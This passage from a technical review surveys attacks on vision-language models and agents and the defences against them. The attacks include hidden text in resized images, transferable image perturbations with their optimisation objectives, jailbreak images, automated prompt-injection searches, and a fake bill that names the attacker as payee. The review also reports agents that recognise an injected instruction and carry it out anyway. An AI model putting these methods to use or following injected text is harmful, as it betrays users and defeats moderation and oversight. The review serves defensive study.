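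It is also unclear what counted as a success. The "decision manipulation rate", which covers any unintended classification or response, equals the success rate in both columns. It therefore adds no independent evidence, and any changed answer may have counted as a success. One of the five prompts asked the model to identify "anomalies or modifications", so a model that noticed the noise could have given a different answer without obeying a hidden instruction. The study did not test how often the answers varied for unaltered pictures. According to the abstract, the attacks also reduced accuracy in multi-step tasks by over 45%, but the results include no such experiment.

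A picture of this size has about 57 million colour values. A couple of dozen queries can change a label, as Liu and colleagues' attack on commercial services showed, but they provide far too little information to turn random noise into a legible sentence. Either the researchers inserted the text in a way the paper doesn't describe, or the successes did not involve hidden text.

Success also varied little with the resizing method, between 86 and 92% for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic. This suggests that resizing had little to do with the result, because an attack based on aliasing depends on which pixels the resizer reads. Trail of Bits had to tailor its pictures to each resizer for that reason. Zeeshan and Satti instead take the small variation as a sign that the attack works on pipelines in general. Sending the same pictures without shrinking them would have tested whether resizing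 mattered.

The 100 trials reused the same 20 pictures, and the gap of four successes between the two search methods could easily be chance. No later version of the paper appears to resolve these problems.

The study does support the narrower claim that someone with free access to a commercial model could send it many altered versions of a picture and, in most trials, eventually get an answer that the researchers counted as a success. It doesn't show that feedback or resizing helped, because the researchers didn't give static pictures the same number of attempts or use unshrunk pictures as a control.

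### Hidden text that survives averaging

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison of pictures made with and without feedback. Its pictures hide words in texture rather than relying on aliasing. An image generator draws a textured scene, such as dense leaves or woven cloth, and works letter shapes into its broader pattern. The texture obscures the words at full size, but shrinking the picture removes much of it.

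The feedback came from a surrogate, the open model Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers kept the pictures in which it could read the words at 64 by 64 pixels but not at 512 by 512, trained the generator on those, and repeated the process. They then made 300 test pictures and did not change them after seeing any target's answers. An attack succeeded if the target reported the hidden words in the small copy but not in the large one:

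| Target | Existing generator, no feedback | After three rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.3% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 47.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 41.1% | 58.8% |

Feedback from a surrogate seems to have added about 18 percentage points to an attack that already worked about 40% of the time. Some of that gain may come from differences in other settings. The existing generator imposed the letters more strongly, which could have made them readable at full size, and the test counts that as a failure. Most of the gain came in the first round, which reached 53.8%. A fourth round lowered the success rate from about 58% to 39% on Claude and from about 63% to 51% on Qwen. Zhao and colleagues think the generator had become too specialised to the pictures it trained on.

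The effect almost disappears at more realistic sizes. When the researchers shrank the same pictures to 128 pixels instead of 64, the average success rate fell to 17.7%, and it fell further to 6.9% at 224 pixels and 5.6% at 336. They describe the 64-pixel test as a stress test and don't assume that deployed models see pictures that small. An aliasing attack, by contrast, can work at any final size if the original is large enough, but only with the right resizer.

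Area scaling and median filtering, which had worked so well for Quiring and colleagues, made almost no difference here. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with either one. JPEG compression, blurring and random masking did no better. Averaging neighbouring pixels removes isolated changes but preserves broad patterns, and these letters are part of the broad pattern. The median filter was also simpler than the one Quiring and colleagues used, and did not target the specific pixels that the resizer uses.

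Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size picture with nine small copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the large one. On 70 attack pictures, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 similar pictures without hidden text. It requires ten model readings for every picture.

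They also tested an attacker who knew about ScaleGuard, and the result shows that an adaptive test can be weak. They retrained the generator once, on eight pictures that had escaped detection. The detector then rejected 27.5% of the attack pictures instead of 40%. But the new pictures worked less well even with the defence off, so the overall success rate was 15%, lower than for the attacker who had ignored ScaleGuard. The two tests used partly different scenes, and the second had only 40 attack pictures. A more persistent attacker might do considerably better.

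The success rates also depend on how strictly one judges whether a model has read the hidden text. When another model applied an exact-match rule to the same 70 pictures, the success rate without a defence was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and ScaleGuard reduced it to 5.7%.

A model can also read a hidden instruction without following it. Zhao and colleagues put their pictures on web pages and had two AI agents browse them. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden text in 67.7% of cases but acted in line with it in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% for the baseline pictures. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30.3%, 3.7% and 1.7%. If each rate covers all 300 pictures, the Gemini agent took five more harmful actions with the attack pictures than with the baseline pictures, and the GPT-4o agent took six more. These differences are too small to establish that the hidden text caused them.

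## Fixed images against GPT, Claude and Gemini

Several fixed attacks failed because the picture was resized, passed through a camera or was sent to an unfamiliar model. Results on models that describe pictures in words were mixed. Images that Hu and colleagues prepared on surrogate models usually fooled GPT-4o but rarely Claude 3.7. Two studies from autumn 2026 report success rates of 64% and 82% on a later Claude model, again with pictures prepared on public models and sent unchanged.

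### Preparing the picture on public models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, describe a method called O-Attack. The attacker takes an original picture x and an unrelated target picture x_T, and looks for a perturbation that makes a model describe x as if it were x_T. The surrogates are three public versions of CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the two belong together. In simplified form, the attack solves

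maximise over δ: mean(v) − λ₁·var(v) + α·[ mean(w) − λ₂·var(w) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

v = cos( F(A(x + δ)), F(B(x_T)) )

w = cos( F(A(x + δ)), G(c_T) ) − cos( F(A(x + δ)), G(c) )

F is the part of CLIP that processes pictures, and G is the part that processes captions. The captions c and c_T describe the original and target pictures. A and B each crop a random piece of a picture and resize it. A cosine near 1 means that two lists point in almost the same direction. So v rises as the altered picture becomes more like the target picture, and w rises as it fits the target caption better than the original one. The attack takes the mean and variance over the three surrogates and ten crops per step. The variance terms penalise a perturbation that works on one surrogate but not the others. The random crops penalise one that works only in one exact position, as the random views do in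 Expectation over Transformation.

M-Attack, an earlier method, uses the same three surrogates and also takes random crops, but it compares only the encoders' final outputs and doesn't use captions. O-Attack also compares several layers just before the output. At every step, O-Attack switches off small parts of the surrogates at random so that the perturbation can't depend too heavily on any one part. Its 300 steps take about four minutes per picture on one graphics card, and it sends nothing to the commercial model until the picture is finished.

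### Success rates on commercial models

Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 random target pictures. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and, separately, the target picture. A language model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.5.

| Model | M-Attack, ε = 16 | O-Attack, ε = 16 | O-Attack, ε = 8 |
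|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% | 53% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 77.1% | – |

The rates in the last column are all whole percentages, so they probably come from about 100 pictures. Chance agreement explains very little of the success. Two older attacks in the same test averaged 2.1% and 0.6%, which suggests descriptions of unrelated pictures rarely score above 0.5.

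The threshold counts some partial matches as successes. The scoring instructions give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or lack details. In one example, the original image showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Most models reported ducks or geese, often beside a colourful dock or boat that looks like a remnant of the fire engine. Gemini called the picture a surreal composite, so a model can report the target and still indicate that the image is abnormal.

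Asking a model to reason for longer didn't protect it. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. The altered pictures also made models worse at answering specific questions. On a standard set of questions about photographs, average accuracy across six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

### How much the target's answers add

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, provide something rare in this field, a comparison of nearly the same attack with and without feedback from its target. Their method, VISTA, first works out which parts of the picture are worth altering. It covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels with grey and asks a model three things: to describe the picture, to say whether the target subject is present, and to describe the picture after a prompt suggesting that it is. Each patch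 receives a score

u = 0.40·D + 0.25·C + 0.20·I + 0.15·S

where D is the change in the plain description, C and I measure how far the other two answers mention the target subject, and S measures any shift in the plain description from the original subject towards the target. Forty patches with three questions each, plus one question about the uncovered picture, make 121 queries. VISTA then optimises the perturbation on eight surrogates and concentrates it where the scores are high.

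The "Proxy" version puts the questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model that the attacker runs locally, so the commercial model sees only the finished picture. The "Victim" version puts them to the commercial model itself. Both used 100 pairs of pictures and an ε of 16:

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100 steps | 81% | 68% | 52% |
| Proxy, 300 steps | 93% | 81% | 64% |
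| Victim, 300 steps | 97% | 85% | 70% |

Feedback added 4 to 6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 100 pairs, although success rates rose on all three models. Tripling the number of steps added 12 or 13 points. Of the three components of refinement, optimisation on surrogates therefore accounts for most of the success. The number of steps contributed to this, but what the attack optimised mattered more. O-Attack succeeded twice as often as M-Attack, although both ran for 300 steps on the same surrogates.

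VISTA also makes limited use of feedback, since it sends all its queries before the optimisation starts and never revises an image that failed. An attacker who sent several finished images and kept whichever worked would probably succeed more often.

Removing the patch scores, which indicate where to alter the picture, cut the Victim version's success rate from 70% to 19% on Claude, but only from 97% to 91% on GPT-5. Scores from Qwen3-VL worked almost as well on Claude as Claude's own, so most of the information in them was not specific to the target model.

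VISTA's rates look high partly because a similarity of 0.3 counted as success. With a threshold of 0.5, the Victim version's rates drop to 69% on GPT-5, 59% on Gemini and 31% on Claude. The looser threshold is defensible, since three human raters agreed with it 93.7% of the time when they judged 300 of the Proxy answers. Smaller perturbations were much less effective, especially on Claude, where the Victim version succeeded 5% of the time at ε = 8 and 1% at ε = 4.

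Both studies tested M-Attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same ε and number of steps, but their success rates were very different. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9%, while Nie and colleagues measured 42.8%, even though their stricter threshold should have produced a lower figure. The studies used different sets of surrogates, and the service may have changed between them. Because results vary this much between studies, the 82% and 64% figures don't establish that O-Attack is the stronger method. The newest models in either study are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the rates may not hold for later ones.

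### Compression, resizing and blur

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also put common kinds of preprocessing in front of two models and sent 50 VISTA pictures through each:

| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, quality 70 to 90 | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

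Each picture accounts for two percentage points here, so JPEG compression and resizing had no clear effect. The resizing test provides little evidence about what happens when a service shrinks a large photograph. VISTA's pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels in the main experiments, and if these did too, resizing to 512 or 768 pixels enlarged them, which discards almost nothing. The commercial services would not have needed to shrink them either, since even OpenAI's "low" detail setting allows 512 by 512 pixels.

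The JPEG result is more informative. Compression mainly removes fine detail, but the perturbations from these attacks contain broad shapes. Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations and found recognisable outlines of objects from the target picture. They did not test compression or resizing.

Noise and blur stopped between a fifth and two fifths of the attacks that had worked. The pictures weren't adapted to the filters or the model, and an attacker who expected a blur could apply it along with the random crops when making the pictures. The test also left out Claude, the hardest to attack of VISTA's three main targets.

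As a final check, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy uploaded 100 selected pictures by hand through the three services' ordinary websites. The attacks worked 92% of the time, compared with an average of 79% in the main test of the Proxy version. They don't explain how they selected the pictures, so the result is good evidence that an attack can survive the websites' unknown preprocessing, but weaker evidence of how often that happens.

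### Why jailbreak images rarely transfer

An earlier study pointed the other way. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tried to make images that work as jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They searched for one image x′ that would work with many different requests:

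minimise over x′: − Σ log p( harmful answer | harmful request, x′ )

The attack optimises an objective summed over the example requests and all the models under attack. In tests on more than 40 open models, it always worked on the models it was optimised against, usually within 500 steps, but had almost no effect on any other model. Optimising against eight models at once jailbroke all eight just as quickly but still failed on every model outside the group.

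The images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one trained on some extra data, an image made to attack one raised the harmfulness score of the other's answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training of the same model weakened the effect. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the image raised the score only from 30% to about 40%. An image made to attack eight near-copies together worked almost fully on a ninth, but nobody outside a company has eight near-copies of its model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that their failure to find transferable jailbreaks doesn't prove that none exist.

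Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Suppose a network first turns its input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then computes its output as a weighted sum, f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network can compute exactly the same outputs from a rotated list, Q⁻¹φ(x), with weights Qᵀw to match. Any change to the input x affects both networks equally, because they agree on every input. A change δ to the internal list is different:

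effect on the first network: w · δ  effect on the second network: w · Qδ

If Q is a random rotation, the second effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. For the strongest δ of a given length, the second effect's average size is about √(2/πH) times that of the first, or 1.2% when H is 4,096.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for many of these models, an image is more like an internal change than an input. Developers often build them by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model, which receives the picture as numbers in its own internal format. Text, by contrast, is an input that all language models share. When they tested a text string optimised against two models on 14 other models, it jailbroke some up to 100% of the time and had no effect on others.

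This seems to conflict with O-Attack, which also works through images. The results probably differ because O-Attack changes what the picture appears to show. All good vision encoders represent a photograph of cats in much the same way, because they were all trained to match such pictures with the word "cat". If an attacker alters a picture so that three encoders represent it as cats, others will tend to do the same. No ordinary picture means "comply with this request", so a jailbreak image has to exploit quirks in how one language model responds to unusual numerical inputs.

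Both studies offer some support for this view. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no transfer even between models with the same vision encoder. Training had adjusted only the language model and the connector between it and the encoder, so both models extracted the same features from the image and the attack must have failed after that step. Nie and colleagues measured how similarly their surrogates and two open target models arranged the same 1,000 pictures, and found strong similarity across several late layers. Rotations like Q don't affect their measure, so two encoders can score highly even if they represent the pictures with quite different numbers.

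Nobody has yet tested the explanation in the most direct way, by pursuing both goals with the same surrogates, crops and targets. The jailbreak experiments used smaller and older models, and a better optimiser might improve jailbreak transfer, as O-Attack did for descriptions.

### What a wrong description can do

A false description does little harm to someone who can see the picture, but it matters more when software acts on the description and nobody checks the picture. In image moderation, the attacker wants the software to misread a picture that people will still see clearly, and a small perturbation achieves this.

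Nie and colleagues tested this by asking models whether each picture from UnsafeBench, a collection of unsafe images, contained a particular kind of unsafe content. Averaged over illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content, O-Attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified their answers with harmless descriptions, such as describing a violent scene as people walking near a wall. These were general-purpose models answering one question. A platform that also used a dedicated classifier or acted on users' reports would have other chances to catch the picture, but detectors of repeated queries would not help.

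People also use models to judge the quality of pictures. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could alter images to raise an image generator's place on a public leaderboard, or to distort the scores that developers use to train generators. The paper's attack pushes a judge towards answering "Yes" to simple questions about what a picture contains, so it again changes what the picture appears to show. Wang, Pang and colleagues designed the attack to transfer between judges with different scoring methods.

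The peer-review evidence is further from a practical attack. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) altered figures in scientific papers to get better reviews from three small open models, with full access to each model. Each review gave eight scores out of 10, and the altered figures raised the total by 9 to 14 points, or between one and two points per score. Zhao and colleagues treat such results as an upper limit, since someone submitting a paper would not have access to the reviewer's weights. In their main tests of commercial models, they inserted written instructions instead. These raised the overall score given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 by at least a point 80% of the time, so inserting text is currently an easier method for a dishonest author than altering pixels.

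Getting a model to give a higher score is also more like making it behave in a chosen way than like changing how it describes an image. If the explanation for the jailbreak failures is right, a perturbation that only raises one model's scores should transfer poorly to other models, but one that makes a graph appear to show a different result might transfer well.

### More robust vision encoders

If these attacks work by misleading the vision encoder, a sturdier encoder should weaken them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this with LLaVA, an open model that normally uses CLIP. They replaced CLIP with encoders that had gone through adversarial training and attacked the whole system with full access and an ε of 8. Captions receive a score for their match with human ones, and questions a percentage of correct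 answers:

| Vision encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, an earlier robust version of CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on web-scale pictures and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

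FARE is trained to keep its outputs close to CLIP's, so that developers can swap it into an existing model. Malik and colleagues think this restriction limits how robust it can become. Their preferred encoder has no such restriction, and they retrained the rest of LLaVA to work with it. The encoder's training on captions also mattered. An encoder adversarially trained only on labelled photographs did worse than FARE under attack and lost nearly half the caption score on clean pictures.

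Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With standard CLIP as the encoder, it lowered the caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model scored zero under attack.

Attacks meant to force a particular caption succeeded almost every time against standard LLaVA but failed most of the time against the new robust versions. The test used 25 photographs with three target captions each and ran for 10,000 steps, compared with O-Attack's 300. Attacks that rely on transfer should be even less likely to succeed against the robust versions. However, the captioning tests only went up to ε = 8, half the limit used for O-Attack's and VISTA's main results. The robust versions also perform worse on clean images, partly in reading text, where accuracy dropped from 42.9% to 39.0% with the preferred encoder.

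Adding random noise to each picture is easier because it needs no retraining. Malik and colleagues found that it raised standard LLaVA's performance under attack from almost nothing to roughly the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged over random noise while optimising the picture. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could still get past it. Attackers of a commercial model know much less, but in VISTA's test their pictures still worked 68% of the time after noise was added, even though they weren't designed to withstand it.

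## Language-model defences tested with fixed and adaptive attacks

An attacker often doesn't need to alter pixels to misdirect a language model, because the model follows written instructions. These attacks can do the most harm against agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, make payments or change files. Prompt injection, the method used to steal Google Calendar data, also works through plain text in emails and web pages. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as one stream, and current models don't reliably separate instructions they should follow from material they should only read.

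A fixed test of a defence tries prompts from a list of known attacks and counts how many work. An adaptive test revises the prompt after each answer, much as the query attacks on image services revised a picture. Many of the results below come from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates a workplace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), AgentDojo combines users' tasks with attackers' tasks in over 900 ways, hides the attacker's text in emails and files, and then checks whether the unwanted action took place, such as a transfer of money.

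### Searching for words instead of pixels

Gradients are a poorer guide for attacks on text than on images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The best-known gradient method, GCG, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens (words or pieces of words), then tests swaps and keeps the best. Optimising a 20-token string typically takes 500 steps, with 512 swaps tested at each step.

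TAP needs no gradient. One language model writes several versions of an injection, and another scores the target's responses. TAP then drops the weaker versions and rewrites the rest. Hofer and colleagues tested TAP and GCG on 80 pairs of tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%.

An attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask or what private data the agent will hold. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, therefore looked for one injection z that works in many conversations:

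maximise over z: average over (u, d) of A( M(u, d, z), d )

In this formula, u is the user's side of the conversation, d is the private data and M is the model's response. A is 1 if the response calls a function that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The approach is the same as Expectation over Transformation, but with invented conversations instead of camera views. Because A is always 0 or 1, it gives a search little guidance, as when an image service returns only a label. For their version of TAP, Shi and colleagues instead measured how many edits would turn the response into the function call they wanted, so a near miss scored better than a complete failure.

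Three automated attacks targeted Gemini 2.0 with no defence against injection in place. In every scenario, at least one attack found an injection that worked in over 70% of 500 test conversations. These rates are close to a worst case because the tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in Google's products, assumed that the agent always opened the malicious message, and counted only the best injection from each attack.

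Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacks changed slightly, and that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to hijack. Google used successful prompt injections to train Gemini 2.5, but Shi and colleagues don't consider training sufficient by itself.

### Government tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which compares known and new attacks on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had been one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

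The specialists developed their attacks on some of the tasks in the workplace environment and measured success on others, so the 81% success rate doesn't come from fitting the attacks to the test. The same attacks also worked in the other three environments. The specialists adapted the attacks only while writing them, and afterwards anyone could have sent the finished text unchanged.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated. CAISI tried each of five hijacking tasks 25 times. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and rose to 80% when a task counted as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked. It stayed below 100% because some tasks were much harder to achieve than others. The tasks' potential harm also varied, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom.

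Hofer and colleagues report a similar rise for GPT-5, from about 5% success for a single attempt to 30% within four. Four attempts at 5% each give at most a 20% chance of any success, so the two figures can't describe the same attempts and may come from different versions of the attack. Injections tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker would have had to tune them on GPT-5 itself or on a more similar model.

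CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but with roughly 19,000 attempts per model, a single failure says little about robustness. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the reverse.

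### Twelve defences and a well-resourced attacker

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported attacks on twelve published defences, most of whose designers had measured success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient methods, which they found unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding the ones that work.
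- Search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful attempts.
- People, through an online contest with over 500 participants.

For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. These are the results for the ten defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% |
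| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
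| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against the other two defences, which were meant to stop jailbreaks.

The MELON result gives some idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With MELON's description and code, the search succeeded 95% of the time. It found injections that took effect only when the user's real request was present, so they did not show up in MELON's second run.

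In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contest participant succeeded in every case. This compares one program with the best result from a crowd, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the program.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Security researchers usually make this assumption, since a system should not depend on its attackers having limited resources. It leaves open how many queries or how much money a break would take, and whether someone could manage it without the advantages these attacks had. The search against the detectors, for example, had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

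### When the adaptive attack does worse

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that needs far fewer resources. It gets no information about which defence is in use, only the number of times each injection worked. A language model receives a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new injection. The attack stops after six rounds and keeps the best injection.

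They ran it against ten defences and five models, using 389 combinations of tasks from AgentDojo. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older and easily hijacked model:

| Defence | User's task completed, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
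| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DataFilter and PIGuard remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, and the last four defences restrict what the agent may do. The adaptive attack succeeded far more often than the fixed one against both filters. It succeeded slightly less often in several other rows, and much less often against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash (34.7%, compared with 50.4% for the fixed attack).

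Most of these reversals occurred because the test required the search to return a new attack, even if an existing one worked better. The search started from existing attacks, including the fixed one. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which is effective when nothing filters it out, and the subtler rewrites were less forceful. A real attacker could send whichever worked best, so the higher of the two rates is the better estimate of the risk. Even that rate is a minimum, since a longer search might find a stronger attack.

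Extra rounds raised the attack's success rate only slightly. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. It fell to 23.4% when the search also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, because the search then concentrated on getting past the filter and produced injections that the agent was less likely to follow. These results make it harder to explain why Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter. They had more computing power, but their tests also differed in other ways.

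The choice of model often mattered more than the defence. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time and the adaptive attack 1.8%. Any defence added to that model would have scored well on the fixed test, even if it had no effect.

One attack on PIGuard shows why filters are easy to get around. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed attack adds a command to the file, and PIGuard deletes most of the command. The adaptive attack makes the file look like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number as the payee. The file contains no obvious command for the filter to find, and the agent pays the attacker because the user told it to pay the bill.

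The adaptive attack succeeds more often when the user leaves more of the decision to the document. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, based on four user requests, but the pattern was the same with other filters.

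### A fixed attack that the defences had not met

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks hijacked web-browsing agents about 92% of the time, averaged over the defences. The fixed attack was nearly as successful. Averaging its reported success rates across the defences gives 81% for agents that use both a page's code and a screenshot, and 78% for agents that see only the screenshot.

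The fixed attack was strong because it differed from those the defences were built to catch. Earlier tests used pop-ups with explicit harmful requests, and several defences stopped almost all of them. Zhang and colleagues used routine-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session has expired, and put the harmful destination in the page's code, where a screenshot doesn't show it. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded a file, typed into a fake login form or granted a permission.

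Adapting the pop-ups raised the attack's success rate substantially only where a defence had worked against the fixed version. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, held the fixed attack to a 15.9% success rate on agents that also use page code. The rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker could see SnapGuard's measurements and rewrite the pop-up over up to ten rounds. Against most of the other defences, the fixed attack already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so adapting it could add little.

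All these attacks targeted agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. The pages that worked on it also hijacked two other open models, unchanged, in 84 to 95% of runs on average. By contrast, Hofer and colleagues' injections did not transfer to GPT-5, though neither of the two open models here was a leading commercial one. A believable login notice also probably depends less on one model's quirks than a string of odd tokens does.

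Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD-2B, on their attack pages. The fixed attack's success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to between 39% and 77%, depending on the type of agent. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A user who has to dismiss that many warnings may well switch the detector off.

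### Training a model to check its own actions

Detectors check whether a piece of text looks like an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) instead proposes checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. The paper's method, RETA, trains a model to write out this check before it uses a tool. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for those that work. It gets an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before, because otherwise it tends to produce many variations of one successful attack.

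Six adaptive attacks on two small open models defended by RETA succeeded on average 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on the other, and none exceeded 7.5%. Against MetaSecAlign, the strongest earlier defence tested, the attacks averaged 12.5% and 5.0%. Each attack ran on only 40 cases, so 7.5% means three successes.

He and colleagues also measured how much less protection the earlier defences gave against adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence rose from an average of 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers had picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them.

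In some of RETA's remaining failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. Nothing outside the model enforced its written judgement. In other cases, it was too cautious and refused to use information from a file even though the user's task depended on it.

### Limits on what an agent may do

An attacker can reword an instruction until a detector lets it through, but rewording doesn't change where the text came from. Several defences therefore use ordinary software outside the model to control its actions based on where the information behind them came from, so a model that has been fooled may still be unable to act on the attacker's instruction.

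CaMeL does this with two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out, while the other reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Before each action, the software checks where details such as a payee or an email address came from. ROPE applies a similar check to each sensitive detail and blocks the action if that detail came from untrusted content. In the example of the bill, it would block the payment because the account number came from the file, even if the file looked natural.

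Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, sets out a simple version of this kind of rule. Every input has a trust level that depends on how it arrived: from the system's operator, the user, a document or the web. Anything the system derives from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels:

trust(result) = min( trust(input 1), trust(input 2), … )

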